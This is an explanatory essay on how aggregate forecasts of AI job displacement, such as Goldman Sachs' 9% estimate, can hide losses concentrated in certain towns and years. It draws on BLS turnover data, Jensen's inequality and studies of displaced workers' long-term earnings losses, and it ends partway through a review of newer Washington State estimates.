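# Why smooth aggregate displacement rates can hide concentrated harm from AI automation

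## What a displacement rate counts and how forecasters produce one

Economists usually forecast job losses from AI as a single displacement rate, the share of workers who will lose their jobs to AI while firms adopt it. In the best-known American forecast, economists at Goldman Sachs expect AI to displace about 9% of US workers, some 15 million people, over ten years. That averages 0.9% a year, which sounds like a rate a large economy could absorb without much trouble.

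Whether it could depends on what a yearly average leaves out, such as how much each displaced worker loses, whether the losses fall in the same few places or years, and how many people never get hired. But the average is useful, and its defenders have good arguments. To judge either side, we need to know what the 9% is a percentage of and how the bank's economists arrived at it.

### Displacement, layoffs, job loss and exposure

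Displacement means losing a job because the employer closed, cut the position or had too little work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics uses a similar official definition in its *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026). It counts only people aged 20 and over, and it includes those who left a job for these reasons or because their plant or company moved or abolished their shift. Someone who quits for a better offer or is fired for stealing is not displaced. By the Bureau's definition, 7.4 million US workers were displaced between January 2023 and December 2025, or about 2.5 million a year.

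The layoff figures in the monthly news cover much more than displacement. Under the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Data Definitions* for its survey of employers, a separation is any departure from a payroll, including quits, retirements, transfers to another site and deaths. Layoffs and discharges are the separations that the employer initiates. They include permanent layoffs, firings for cause, the end of seasonal jobs, and suspensions of more than a week after which the worker comes back. A lifeguard whose contract runs out in September counts as a layoff but would not normally count as displaced.

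Both of those measures count workers leaving, but statisticians also count jobs appearing and disappearing. If a worker quits and the employer hires a replacement, there is a separation and a hire but no job is lost. If the employer leaves the position unfilled instead, a job is lost but nobody has been displaced. Gross job loss is the number of jobs that disappear at shrinking and closing workplaces, and net job loss subtracts the jobs that appear elsewhere. The two can differ widely. In the last quarter of 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Business Employment Dynamics* (2026), private employers shed 7.2 million jobs and added 7.8 million, for a net gain of 0.6 million. Economists call this constant turnover churn.

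The last term, exposure, is the one that readers most often mistake for a forecast. An occupation's exposure is the share of its tasks that AI could do or speed up. Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the US Labor Market?* (2026) repeats the bank's estimate that AI could automate tasks making up 25% of all US work hours. It also forecasts that 6–7% of workers will lose their jobs. In mid-2025, the bank's team estimated that about 2.5% of employment would be at risk if the AI uses of that time spread to the whole economy. These figures do not contradict each other, because only the 6–7% is a forecast of displacement.

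Exposure and displacement differ because a job is a bundle of tasks. Neil Thompson, an MIT researcher, gave the example of taxi drivers on the Goldman Sachs podcast *Exchanges* in June 2026. Satellite navigation took over the most expert part of the job, knowing the routes. That let many more people do it, so wages fell and the number of drivers rose. By Thompson's account, spell-checkers took over the easy part of proofreading, and a smaller number of proofreaders earned more for the hard part that remained. Both occupations were highly exposed, so exposure alone would not have predicted whether employment would rise or fall.

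### From a productivity assumption to 9%

Joseph Briggs, who co-leads Goldman Sachs' global economics team, produced the first version of the forecast with his colleague Sarah Dong. In *How Will AI Affect the Global Workforce?* (2025), they start by assuming that once firms have fully adopted generative AI (systems that produce text, code, images and the like), labor productivity in the US and other rich countries will be about 15% higher than it would otherwise have been. This is a one-time rise in the level of productivity, which adds roughly 1.5 percentage points to annual growth if spread over ten years.

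The second ingredient is history. When earlier technologies raised productivity, some workers lost their jobs, and economists can estimate how many for each point of productivity gained. In the June 2026 version, according to PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs Says AI Will Eliminate 15 Million US Jobs* (2026), each 1% of technology-driven productivity growth raises the job destruction rate by 0.5 to 0.6 over the following two years. (The Miami Herald's *Goldman Sachs sends strong wake-up call to Americans on AI job impact* gives it as about half a percentage point.)

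Multiplying the 15% productivity gain by 0.5 gives 7.5% displaced, and multiplying it by 0.6 gives 9%. The headline figure is therefore at the top of the range that the published inputs produce. It is proportional to both inputs, so a productivity gain of 10% would give 5–6% displaced.

Only the 15% is specific to AI. The link from productivity to job loss comes from older technologies, so the forecast assumes that AI will displace about as many people per unit of extra output as those did. The actual ratio could be higher or lower. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist on the same podcast, thinks current investment leans too far toward replacing workers and too little toward tools that make them more useful, which would raise the ratio. Thompson points out that AI is much broader than a spreadsheet but also less reliable, so it is harder to leave running without a person nearby, which would lower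 the ratio.

Goldman has raised its displacement estimate without changing its productivity assumption. In August 2025 Briggs and Dong estimated that 6–7% of the workforce would be displaced, with a range of 3% to 14% under other assumptions. They kept the 6–7% estimate in January 2026, in a paper covered by Edwards (2026) in *'Humans could go the way of horses'*, and in March, when Fortune (2026) put it at roughly 11 million jobs. By June the estimate was about 9%, or 15 million workers. In October Briggs wrote that up to 9% of workers could be displaced and that slower hiring would lower employment by another 3%, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*. That 3% is roughly 5 million jobs that employers would never fill, and it does not belong in a displacement rate because nobody loses a job when an employer decides not to hire.

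The increase from 6–7% to 9% comes from a change in how Goldman measures the historical link, not from a new judgment about how good AI has become. PYMNTS reported that the earlier method looked at the stock of unemployed workers, while the later one looks at the flow of workers out of their jobs. Counting the flow should give a larger number because it includes people who find new work quickly. The Bureau of Labor Statistics decides who is unemployed by what people were doing in one week of the month, generally the week containing the 12th. Someone who loses a job on March 20 and starts another on April 5 had work in both the March and April weeks, so a forecaster who infers job losses from unemployment will miss that person.

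The wording has also changed. On the podcast in June, Briggs first described the 9% as workers who would be "reallocated to new positions", then called them "displaced". Lichtenberg noticed that only "displaced" appears in the October note. Both words describe the same event, but "reallocated" assumes that the workers find new jobs.

The revision from 6–7% to 9% falls well within Goldman's original range of 3–14%. Spread over a decade, that range is 0.3% to 1.4% of the workforce per year.

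### Setting 0.9% a year beside ordinary churn

The US labor force, meaning everyone who has a job or is looking for one, was 170.7 million in October 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). An annualized displacement rate of 0.9% is therefore about 1.5 million people a year, or 130,000 a month. In March, before the revision, Goldman Sachs chief economist Jan Hatzius gave a similar estimate as a number of jobs in Goldman Sachs Asset Management's *The Five-Minute Brief* (2026): "a million jobs a year, 2 million jobs a year, maybe more".

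A year of AI displacement at Goldman's average pace would come to less than one month of ordinary layoffs. Employers laid off or discharged 1.8 million workers in June 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026). The bureau's later *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Summary* (2026) lists 1.8 million for August and 1.6 million for September.

But how small 1.5 million a year looks depends a great deal on the kind of turnover used for comparison. The table sets it against each of the Bureau's measures, annualized where the Bureau counts by month or quarter.

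| Ordinary US turnover | Approximate number per year | AI displacement at 0.9% a year, as a share of it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All separations (5.4 million in June 2026) | 65 million | 2% |
| Gross job losses, private sector (7.2 million in late 2025) | 29 million | 5% |
| Layoffs and discharges (1.8 million in June 2026) | 22 million | 7% |
| Displaced workers (7.4 million over 2023–25) | 2.5 million | about 60% |

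Only the last row matches the definition of displacement, and by that measure AI would raise the number of displaced workers by more than half. The 2.5 million is probably too low, because the Bureau surveys households up to three years after the event, and people who quickly found another job may not mention the one they lost. The second row is also defensible, because Goldman's historical link is to job destruction, which includes jobs that disappear when a worker quits and the employer does not replace them. To the extent that Goldman's 9% includes such jobs, it overstates the number of people pushed out. However, Briggs describes the 15 million as people "having to find new jobs", which is displacement.

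Commentators who play down the numbers tend to use the first row. *The Robots Are Coming*, a newsletter from the American Action Forum, a Washington think tank, calculates that if every US employer cut the same share of its staff as Amazon (30,000 jobs, or close to a tenth by the newsletter's reckoning), the country would lose 16.4 million jobs. It describes this as a bit over three months of normal separations. The arithmetic is right, but most separations are quits (3.4 million of the 5.3 million in September 2026), which are usually voluntary. The same 16.4 million equals about nine months of layoffs and discharges, or more than six years of displacement.

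### From a flow of job losses to an unemployment rate

A displacement rate measures a flow, the number of people displaced per year, while the unemployment rate is based on a stock, the number of people without work at a given moment. In October 2026, 7.1 million people in the US were unemployed, 4.1% of the labor force. That count includes people who had no work in the survey week, were available for work, and had looked for it in the past four weeks. Workers waiting to be recalled from a layoff need not have looked.

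The usual way to get from the flow to the stock is to multiply by time:

extra unemployment rate ≈ annual displacement rate × average spell without work, in years

A waiting room works the same way. If 12 people arrive every hour and each waits half an hour, about 6 people will be in the room. If 0.9% of the labor force loses work each year and each person takes a year to find another job, then at any moment the people still looking are those who lost their jobs in the past year, so unemployment is 0.9 percentage points higher. If they take six months, it is 0.45 points higher, and if they take three months, it is a little over 0.2 points higher. Briggs said in June that the peak effect would be below one point if the losses are spread over ten years and most workers find new jobs within a year. That is this formula with an unemployment spell of one year.

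The Bureau's data suggest that displaced workers spend an average of about seven months unemployed. Of the 7.4 million people displaced in 2023–25, 19.3%, or about 1.4 million, were unemployed in January 2026. Dividing that by the roughly 2.5 million people displaced each year gives seven months. The estimate is rough and probably too high, because the 2.5 million is probably too low. Applying seven months to Goldman's 0.9% gives about half a percentage point of extra unemployment.

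The same calculation for layoffs of every kind gives an average of about eight weeks of unemployment per layoff. About 3.2 million of the people unemployed in October had lost a job or finished a temporary one, and employers make roughly 21 million layoffs and discharges a year. Many laid-off workers go straight to another job or back to their old one. By this estimate, a displaced worker adds nearly four times as much to unemployment as a typical laid-off worker, which is the main reason that comparing 1.5 million displacements with 22 million layoffs makes the forecast look milder than it is.

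The time displaced workers spend unemployed can also change. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* that finding a new job was taking about five weeks longer. At Goldman's average pace of displacement, five more weeks for every displaced worker would add a little under 0.1 percentage points to the unemployment rate.

Goldman used a different method to reach its unemployment figure. Briggs and Dong found in 2025 that the US jobless rate typically rises by 0.3 percentage points for every one-point gain in technology-driven productivity growth. An extra 1.5 points of growth a year, times 0.3, is 0.45, close to the half-point they published. In January 2026 they raised this to a peak of about 0.6 points, or a million more unemployed people, and in March Briggs gave the same 0.6 for a decade-long transition. It is reassuring that two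 quite different methods give such similar results.

Both methods also give a larger answer when adoption is faster, since the same number of people then lose their jobs in fewer years. Briggs said in March that "if it's more frontloaded, the impacts on the economy are much larger." *Don't Expect an AI Job Apocalypse* (2026), an American Enterprise Institute commentary, summarizes the January paper's estimates of this effect. If adoption is faster, or if AI displaces more workers than past technologies did, the peak rises to about 1.2 points. If both happen, it reaches 2.4 points, or about 4 million people. The displacement rate that most newspapers quote goes with the 0.6-point peak.

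The flow of displaced workers and the stock of unemployed workers also differ because a displaced worker who stops looking for work leaves the labor force and is no longer counted as unemployed. In January 2026, 13.1% of workers displaced in the previous three years were neither working nor looking for work, though some had presumably retired. A shrinking labor force can also lower the national unemployment rate while jobs are being lost, with or without AI. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, but the unemployment rate fell to 4.0% because the labor force shrank by about 178,000.

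### The case for using the average

Economists who are comfortable with a figure like 0.9% a year rest their case mainly on job creation, not on the monthly layoff count. Briggs said on the podcast that the US economy creates around 30 million jobs a year and destroys about 29 million, which matches the Bureau's quarterly figures multiplied by four. A 5% increase in job creation would add 1.5 million jobs a year, as many as AI would displace. On this view, the gross figure shows how many people have to move, and the net figure shows whether there are enough jobs for them. Briggs expects no net loss over the long run. Goldman Sachs' *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost* (2026) estimates that hiring in occupations where AI helps workers made up for part of the losses in occupations where it replaces them, leaving a net drag of about 16,000 jobs a month and an unemployment rate 0.1 points higher.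 Economists at the Swiss bank UBS, quoted by Fortune (2026), also expect no simple or lasting rise in unemployment, and describe a race between job destruction and job creation.

The second argument is that this kind of unemployment has been temporary in the past. Briggs and Dong found that the effect of a technology-driven rise in productivity on unemployment disappears within two years. They attribute this to the new occupations that technology creates. About 60% of US workers today are in occupations that did not exist in 1940, and these account for more than 85% of employment growth since then. Past predictions of the end of work have a poor record. AEI's *Goldman* (2025) converted the first forecast into about 860,000 newly unemployed people and called that "neither insignificant nor catastrophic", which seems like a reasonable description of half a point of temporary unemployment.

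Acemoglu disputes the step from history to forecast. He said on the podcast that no economic law makes job creation match job destruction, and that creation has mostly fallen short since the late 1970s. Workers without a college degree fared worst: the employment rate for men in that group has fallen considerably, and their wages have stagnated. If AI only repeated that period, this time affecting office workers instead of factory workers, he thinks it would cause limited net job losses, below 2–4% over the next five years. Because his forecast is for net losses, it is not really lower than Goldman's 9%, which is gross, and it is the more pessimistic of the two for the long run.

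His example also shows the limits of Briggs and Dong's two-year finding, which is based on the national unemployment rate. That rate returns to normal whether displaced workers find jobs as good as their old ones, take much worse jobs, or stop looking. So the finding is good evidence that technology has not produced lasting mass unemployment in the US, but much weaker evidence that the displaced workers were all right after two years.

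The third argument is practical: a single number suits national policy. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, sets one interest rate for the whole country, so it needs to know how far AI will move total employment and unemployment. Budget officials planning for unemployment benefits and lost income tax need much the same information. Knowing which accountants in which towns lose their jobs would mostly not help them, and anyone can check a single number against the monthly data. Briggs said in March that the Fed may cut rates if AI pulls some job losses forward. But using the number to set rates depends on the timing of job losses as much as on the total, and his October note found that automation has mostly displaced workers during recessions, when unemployment was already rising.

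## How one average can describe very different amounts of harm

To get from 15 million displaced workers to 0.9% a year, a forecaster adds up the losses in every town and occupation, divides by the size of the workforce, and divides again by ten years. The arithmetic is correct, but nobody can tell from the 0.9% who loses their jobs, where, or in which years. Those details matter if a job loss does more harm when many others happen around it.

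### What the arithmetic throws away

Averaging job losses over ten years hides when they happened. The average is 0.9% a year if 0.9% of workers lose their jobs every year, and also if none do for eight years and then 4.5% do in each of the last two. Briggs's forecast of a modest rise in unemployment applies only to the first case.

Dividing by the workforce mixes the 0.9% of workers who lose a job with the 99.1% who don't. Averaging over only the displaced workers also hides differences in harm. Hanushek, Janssen and colleagues (2025), in *Adjusters and Casualties*, compared workers from West German firms that closed between 2000 and 2005 with similar workers whose firms survived. A small number of catastrophic losses accounted for most of the average loss. The most common loss was only about three months' pay over five years, and nearly a quarter of the displaced workers earned more than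 their comparison group. The average therefore overstates the loss for most of these workers and badly understates it for a few.

A national rate hides differences between places. Austin, Glaeser and Summers (2018) report in *Jobs for the Heartland* that over 35% of men aged 25–54 in Flint, Michigan, had no job in 2016, compared with 5% in Alexandria, Virginia.

In a net figure, one person's new job also cancels out another person's lost one. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported a net gain of 88,000 private-sector jobs in the first quarter of 2026, after 609,000 in the quarter before. Almost the same number of jobs disappeared in both quarters, so the net figure is a poor guide even to how many jobs employers cut. The Bureau's gross figures also leave out some losses, because they count only the net change at each workplace. An office that lays off 50 clerks and hires 50 engineers has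 lost no jobs by this measure.

### A hundred towns

Suppose every displacement costs $50,000. Then 9,000 displacements cost $450 million, whether they all happen in one town in March or are spread across a hundred towns over a year. Total harm is the number of job losses times a constant, which economists call a linear relationship, so a forecaster can calculate it from just the average rate and the size of the workforce.

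Something close to it does occur. Kline and Moretti (2013), in *Local Economic Development, Agglomeration Economies, and the Big Push*, studied the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal program that built dams and roads in a poor region from 1933 onward. Factories become more productive when other factories are nearby, so drawing industry into the valley might have made the whole country more productive. But the strength of this effect was the same everywhere. What the valley gained from having more factories nearby, other regions lost, and the national total depended only on how much industry there was. (The dams and roads did raise national productivity directly.)

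Now suppose that harm depends on how many other people nearby are losing their jobs. A hypothetical country has 100 towns with 10,000 workers each and an annual displacement rate of 0.9%, so 9,000 people lose their jobs each year. Each town can find new work for up to 200 displaced people a year, and nobody moves between towns.

In case A, every town loses 90 jobs. Each town can re-employ all 90 people, so nobody is still waiting for work at the end of the year. In case B, ten towns lose 900 jobs each and the other ninety lose none. Each of those ten towns re-employs 200 people, which leaves 700 still waiting in each and 7,000 in all. The table adds two cases in between.

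| Towns that lose jobs | Jobs lost in each | National rate | Still waiting after a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 (case A) | 90 | 0.9% | 0 |
| 50 | 180 | 0.9% | 0 |
| 25 | 360 | 0.9% | 4,000 |
| 10 (case B) | 900 | 0.9% | 7,000 |

Concentrating the losses does no harm here until a town runs out of places. They could fall on as few as 45 towns, at 200 each, without anyone having to wait.

The country has room for 20,000 displaced workers in every row, more than twice as many as it needs. In case B, 18,000 of those places are in towns where nobody lost a job. If people moved freely, case B would be as harmless as case A, so the difference depends heavily on the assumption that they don't. That assumption is exaggerated, but Americans do move less than they used to. Austin and his coauthors report that the share moving to another county each year was at least 6% from 1950 to 1992 and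 at most 3.9% from 2008 until they wrote.

### Jensen's inequality

Harm in each town is a convex function of the number of jobs lost there, meaning that each extra job loss does at least as much harm as the one before. In this example, the first 200 losses do no harm, and each one after that leaves another person waiting.

For any convex function, the average of the function's values is at least as large as its value at the average. This is Jensen's inequality, after the Danish mathematician Johan Jensen. Let d₁, d₂ and so on be the displacement rates in the towns, let w₁, w₂ and so on be the towns' shares of the national workforce (which add up to 1), and let H(d) be the harm per worker in a town with displacement rate d. If H is convex, then

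w₁H(d₁) + w₂H(d₂) + … + wₙH(dₙ) ≥ H(w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ)

The left side is the actual harm per worker, and the right side is what it would be if every town had the national rate. In the example, harm is the share of a town's workers who are still waiting, so H(d) is zero up to a rate of 2% and d minus 2% above that. In case B, the left side is 0.1 × 7% + 0.9 × 0 = 0.7% of workers, which is the 7,000 people, and the right side is H(0.9%) = 0. The two sides are equal when every town has the same rate, or when H is a straight line over the range of the towns' rates. The same inequality also applies across years, with d₁ as the rate in the first year.

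If the graph of H bent downward instead, the inequality would reverse and bunching would reduce total harm. This could happen if, for example, the closure of a huge plant brought in federal money that a hundred small layoffs would not. So we can't tell from Jensen's inequality alone whether the average understates the harm from AI. We also need evidence of which way the curve bends in real labor markets.

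### How abrupt changes make a smooth line

If case B ran for ten years, with a different ten towns losing 900 jobs each year, the country would lose 0.9% of its jobs every year. Each town would lose 9% of its jobs in a single year, which averages 0.9% a year over the decade. A forecaster would need figures for each town in each year to see this bunching, because neither the yearly national totals nor each town's total for the decade would show it.

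A town that loses 900 jobs has 700 people waiting for work after one year, 500 after two, 300 after three and 100 after four. If ten more towns each lost 900 jobs every year, 16,000 people, or 1.6% of the workforce, would be waiting at the end of every year from the fourth onward. If every town lost 90 jobs a year instead, no one would be waiting at year's end.

In *Thoughts on AI's Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, Guy Berger (2026), who writes a newsletter on the labor market, predicts that the total change from AI will take years and probably decades, but that individual roles will sometimes change fast. He imagines "a very long sequence of irregularly staggered occasionally-rapid transitions" rather than a slow evolution happening everywhere in parallel. He also expects heavy gross disruption with little net effect on employment, and he considers aggregate indicators poor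 measures of AI's impact. He warns readers not to trust confident predictions, including his own.

A national displacement rate can look smooth even when the individual changes are abrupt, as long as they come at unrelated dates. An insurer's total payout for house fires stays fairly steady from year to year although each fire is sudden. If many changes share a trigger, such as a recession or a new AI product that thousands of firms buy at once, the national rate jumps too. A smooth national rate is therefore decent evidence that the changes are staggered, but little evidence that each one is gradual. *Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) uses the same idea in a model of AI adoption, where a smooth curve describes the whole economy while individual firms may adopt in large steps.

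Some evidence suggests that individual jobs change gradually. Thompson said on the June Goldman Sachs podcast that his research finds AI's abilities advancing mostly gradually and with warning, and only sometimes in sudden jumps that hit a few workers. If employers adopted AI in the same way, a smooth average would fairly describe what most workers experience. But his finding is about what AI can do, and he expects adoption to lag well behind that and to reach large businesses before small ones. A single employer's decision to automate a department can also be sudden for the people in it.

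### Does harm per job loss rise with the local rate?

It is hard to measure how other local layoffs affect someone who loses a job, because places with many layoffs usually have weak economies as well. That person might have done badly even if nobody else had been laid off. Blank and Maghzian (2024), in *The Labor Market Spillovers of Job Destruction*, get around this by looking at large national firms. When a retail chain cuts staff in the rest of the country, it tends to cut staff in Boston too, for reasons unrelated to Boston. They use these cuts to isolate the effect of extra local job losses, with pay records covering nearly all private-sector jobs in 24 states.

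In one study, when the local job destruction rate rose by one percentage point, each worker who lost a job in a mass layoff lost a further 1.2% of previous earnings. That is about $700 a year for six years, which makes the loss 4% larger than average. Half of the extra loss came from longer spells without work and half from lower pay afterward. This is good evidence of convexity, since each worker loses more when more people nearby are losing their jobs.

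If this estimate applied to the hundred towns, the extra 0.9 points of job destruction in case A would raise each displaced worker's loss by 3.6%, and the extra 9 points in case B would raise it by 36%. The same 9,000 people would therefore lose about 30% more pay in total in case B than in case A. The 30% is only a rough figure, because it extends a one-point estimate to nine points and because Blank and Maghzian's markets are single industries within cities rather than whole towns. Still, it suggests that harm in real labor markets rises much more gradually as job losses become concentrated than it does in the example, where the number of people still waiting went from zero to 7,000.

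They also estimate that each extra job lost costs other workers in the same market about $17,000 a year in total. Roughly two-thirds of this falls on people who still have jobs but whose pay grows more slowly. In their estimates, that part is proportional to the number of jobs lost, so it would be about the same whether the losses were spread out or concentrated, and a forecaster could account for it with a higher cost per displacement. Employers gain some of what workers lose because they can hire more cheaply, but in their model this offsets less than half of the workers' loss.

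The curve may bend this way because retraining capacity is limited, as in Levy Yeyati's model. Mercan, Schoefer and Sedláček (2024) propose another reason in *A Congestion Theory of Unemployment Fluctuations*. They argue that when firms hire many unemployed people at once, each additional hire is worth less to the firms, so they create fewer jobs. Mercan et al. calculate that this accounts for 30–40% of the fluctuations in US unemployment.

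Comparisons of weaker and stronger places support the same conclusion, but less firmly. Austin and his coauthors found that, for the same increase in competition from Chinese imports, joblessness among men aged 25–54 rose by about 1.4 percentage points in the tenth of areas where it was already highest, compared with 0.8 points elsewhere. This is consistent with a convex curve, in which a new shock does more damage on top of old ones. But those areas may be fragile for some other reason, and the researchers call their results "merely suggestive".

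Job losses in a region can also differ from job losses among the people who worked there. Gathmann, Helm and Schönberg, in *Spillover Effects of Mass Layoffs*, found that German regions hit by a mass layoff lost many more jobs than the layoff itself cut. The effect on the employment of people working there at the time was considerably smaller. Measuring harm only by counting jobs in each region would therefore overstate the damage to the original workers.

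### Understated harm and concealed harm

Critics of averages often claim both that the average understates the total harm and that it conceals who bears it. Only the first claim depends on convexity.

If every displacement costs exactly $50,000, as assumed earlier, cases A and B both cost $450 million, and the average gives the right total. But in case A the cost averages $450 per worker in every town, while in case B it averages $4,500 per worker in ten towns and nothing in the other ninety. The national rate hides this difference however the labor market works. It also hides that in both cases 9,000 people each lose $50,000 and the other 991,000 lose nothing, even though case A spreads the job losses evenly across towns.

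Most people would say that one family losing $50,000 is worse than ten families losing $5,000 each, even though the total is the same, because the last dollars lost come out of rent and food. On that view, harm is convex in the size of each person's loss, and Jensen's inequality applies again, this time across people. This is partly a judgment about how to value losses, and economists differ on whether to include it in their calculations. Levy Yeyati's welfare calculation, for instance, gives displaced workers no extra weight, so any harm he finds from bunching comes from the labor market alone.

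The two claims also need different evidence. If economists showed that towns absorb large layoffs as easily as small ones, that would refute the first claim for places but would not affect the second. The Tennessee Valley result fits this pattern. The clustering of factories there had no net national effect, but the regions that would otherwise have had those factories were still worse off.

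## How much a displaced worker loses, and for how long

The $50,000 loss per displacement in the hundred-town example was made up. Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, estimate that American men who lost long-held jobs in mass layoffs between 1980 and 2005 lost about $78,000 each in 2000 dollars, or 1.7 years of their previous pay. Most of the loss came after they returned to work, because they earned less than before, so a forecast that counts only months of unemployment will miss most of it.

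### Comparing displaced workers with workers who stayed

A man who earned $22,000 a year before a layoff and earns $20,000 five years later has lost more than $2,000 a year, because his old pay would have gone up. Economists estimate the full loss by tracking the pay of similar workers who kept their jobs.

Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993), in *Long-term earnings losses of high-seniority displaced workers*, used the pay reports that Pennsylvania's employers filed for tax purposes to follow the quarterly earnings of 5% of the state's workers from 1974 to 1986. They counted workers as displaced if they had been with one firm since at least 1974 and left it between 1980 and 1986, at a time when its employment was at least 30% below its late-1970s peak. The reports don't include reasons for leaving, but workers who left firms that had shrunk this much probably didn't quit. The comparison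 workers had as much seniority and stayed with their firms through 1986.

Workers who left in the last quarter of 1981 had earned an average of $21,900 a year in 1974–79 (in 1987 dollars), while the stayers had earned $24,700. By 1986 the displaced workers earned $19,800 and the stayers $27,800. The gap had held steady for years before the firms got into trouble, so Jacobson and his coauthors assume that it would have stayed at about $2,800 without the layoffs. Instead it grew to $8,000, so displacement was costing these workers $5,200 a year, or 24% of their old pay. The same sum can be written as a difference between two changes, which is why economists call the method difference-in-differences:

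loss = stayers' change in pay − displaced workers' change in pay = $3,100 − (−$2,100) = $5,200

A simple before-and-after comparison would have shown only the $2,100 loss. A comparison starting from 1981 instead of the 1970s would have shown a loss of about $500, because these workers' pay had already dropped before they left. About half of that earlier drop came from temporary layoffs.

Across all workers displaced between 1980 and 1986, the loss was about 40% of previous pay in the first year and about a quarter in the fifth, with little recovery after the third. Time out of work explained at most a quarter of the loss. These figures leave out the roughly 25% of displaced workers who never again had earnings in Pennsylvania, because some had probably moved to another state. Including them would have raised the estimated losses by about 15 percentage points.

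### Twenty years of Social Security records

Western Pennsylvania in the early 1980s, with unemployment above 10%, was an unusually bad place to lose a job. Davis and von Wachter cover the whole country, using a 1% sample of men's Social Security earnings records from 1974 to 2008. Their displaced workers were 50 or younger, had at least three years with an employer of 50 or more people, and left while that employer was cutting at least 30% of its staff over two years, with no quick rebound in employment. They compared these workers with similar men who stayed with their employers that year and the next two.

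Men who lost their jobs in an expansion earned 25% less in the first year than they otherwise would have, and about 10% less ten to twenty years later. Men who lost their jobs in a recession earned 39% less in the first year and 15–20% less ten to twenty years later.

To turn a path like this into one number, Davis and von Wachter add up the losses over 20 years and discount later years by 5% a year, because a dollar in the future is worth less than a dollar today:

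present-value loss = L₁ + L₂/1.05 + L₃/1.05² + … + L₂₀/1.05¹⁹

L₁ is the pay lost in the first year, L₂ the pay lost in the second, and so on. A steady loss of 10% of pay for 20 years adds up to two years' pay without discounting and 1.3 years' pay with discounting. Losses in the second decade are extrapolated from the average rate at which losses faded in the data.

The loss depends heavily on the state of the economy when the layoff happens.

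| US unemployment rate in the year of the layoff | Share of years, 1980–2005 | Average loss, in years of previous pay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 5% | 23% | 1.06 |
| 5.0–5.9% | 35% | 1.56 |
| 6.0–6.9% | 13% | 1.58 |
| 7.0–7.9% | 21% | 2.07 |
| 8% or more | 8% | 2.82 |

The first two rows together average 1.4 years of pay, matching Davis and von Wachter's figure for unemployment below 6%. The bottom row is much less certain than the others. It covers 8% of the 26 years, or about two years, both in the early 1980s, so the 2.8 describes one very deep recession. A straight line through all the years rises more gently, from 1.6 years of pay at 5% unemployment to 2.5 at 9%, and the unemployment rate accounts for only about a quarter of the variation between years.

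The 1.7-year average weights good and bad years equally. Since employers lay off many more people in bad years, the average displaced man lost more. Women lost about 1.5 years of pay. These figures cover only earnings. Davis and von Wachter note that even Germany's generous unemployment insurance replaces only a modest share of such losses.

Estimates of these losses could be too high if firms lay off their weakest workers, who would have fallen behind anyway. Davis and von Wachter describe a test that avoids this problem by comparing everyone at firms with mass layoffs, including those who kept their jobs, with everyone at other firms. A manager's choice of whom to lay off can't affect that comparison, and the estimated losses were very similar.

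### Which comparison group is fair

Choosing which workers to compare with displaced workers is difficult. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1992), an earlier paper by Jacobson and his coauthors from the Pennsylvania project, defines the loss relative to a worker who could "keep his or her job indefinitely". Few workers can, since even someone who avoids a layoff this year might lose the job next year.

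The choice of comparison group can make job loss look more harmful than it is. In the Cleveland Fed's *Measuring the True Impact of Job Loss on Future Earnings* (2017), Pawel Krolikowski simulated 10,000 workers who all earn 10 when employed, have a 15% chance of losing their job in each period, and always find another at the same pay one period later. Losing a job does them no lasting harm. But compared with workers who never lose a job, those who lose one seem to earn 1.5 less on average in every later period, because 15% of them are out of work again at any time and nobody in the comparison group is.

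Krolikowski's *Choosing a Control Group for Displaced Workers* (2018) applied both methods to a survey that followed American families from 1968 to 2009. With either method, earnings fell by about 30% at first. Compared with people who never lost a job, displaced workers had barely recovered ten years later. Compared with people who didn't lose a job that year, they regained about 20 percentage points in ten years, and from the eighth year on their loss was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Switching to the second comparison group lowered the estimated long-run loss from 25% to as little as 5%.

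How long the loss lasts has a large effect on its present value. By Davis and von Wachter's formula, a permanent 25% loss costs a worker 3.3 years of pay over 20 years. A loss that starts at 30% and shrinks steadily to nothing over eight years costs about 1.2 years of pay. Krolikowski's correction therefore matters a lot for whether the damage is permanent, but even under the smaller estimate a displaced worker loses more than a year's pay.

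The correction may itself understate the losses. Displaced workers are more likely to lose their next job, and if the first layoff caused the second, the second loss should count as part of the first. Krolikowski finds that in more realistic simulations his method gives a lower bound and the older one an overestimate. Davis and von Wachter's estimate is less prone to overstating losses than Jacobson's, because their comparison workers only had to stay with their employer for three years. However, they excluded men who quit or left in smaller layoffs, and putting those men back in the comparison group cuts the estimated losses by about a quarter.

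Economists can also underestimate a worker's losses by matching on something the layoff changed. *Difference-in-differences with "bad controls"* (2026) uses occupation as its example. If a laid-off accountant now drives a delivery van, it makes sense to compare her with other accountants. Comparing her with other drivers would hide most of what she lost, because the layoff is the reason she is a driver.

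### Newer estimates from Washington State and Europe

Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury (2018), in *Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses*, studied workers in Washington State who had at least six years' tenure and lost their jobs in 2008–10. Five years later they earned about 16% less than the comparison group. That is a smaller loss than in Pennsylvania, but the main sample included only people who claimed unemployment benefits at some point between 2002 and 2014, so everyone in the comparison group had also been through at least a temporary layoff. Without that restriction, the loss after five years was 23%. Extended over 20 years, the losses come to about 2.5 years of pay with the restriction and 3.5 without it. The higher figure is above anything in Davis and von Wachter's table, partly because the comparison workers had to stay with the same employer until the end of 2014.

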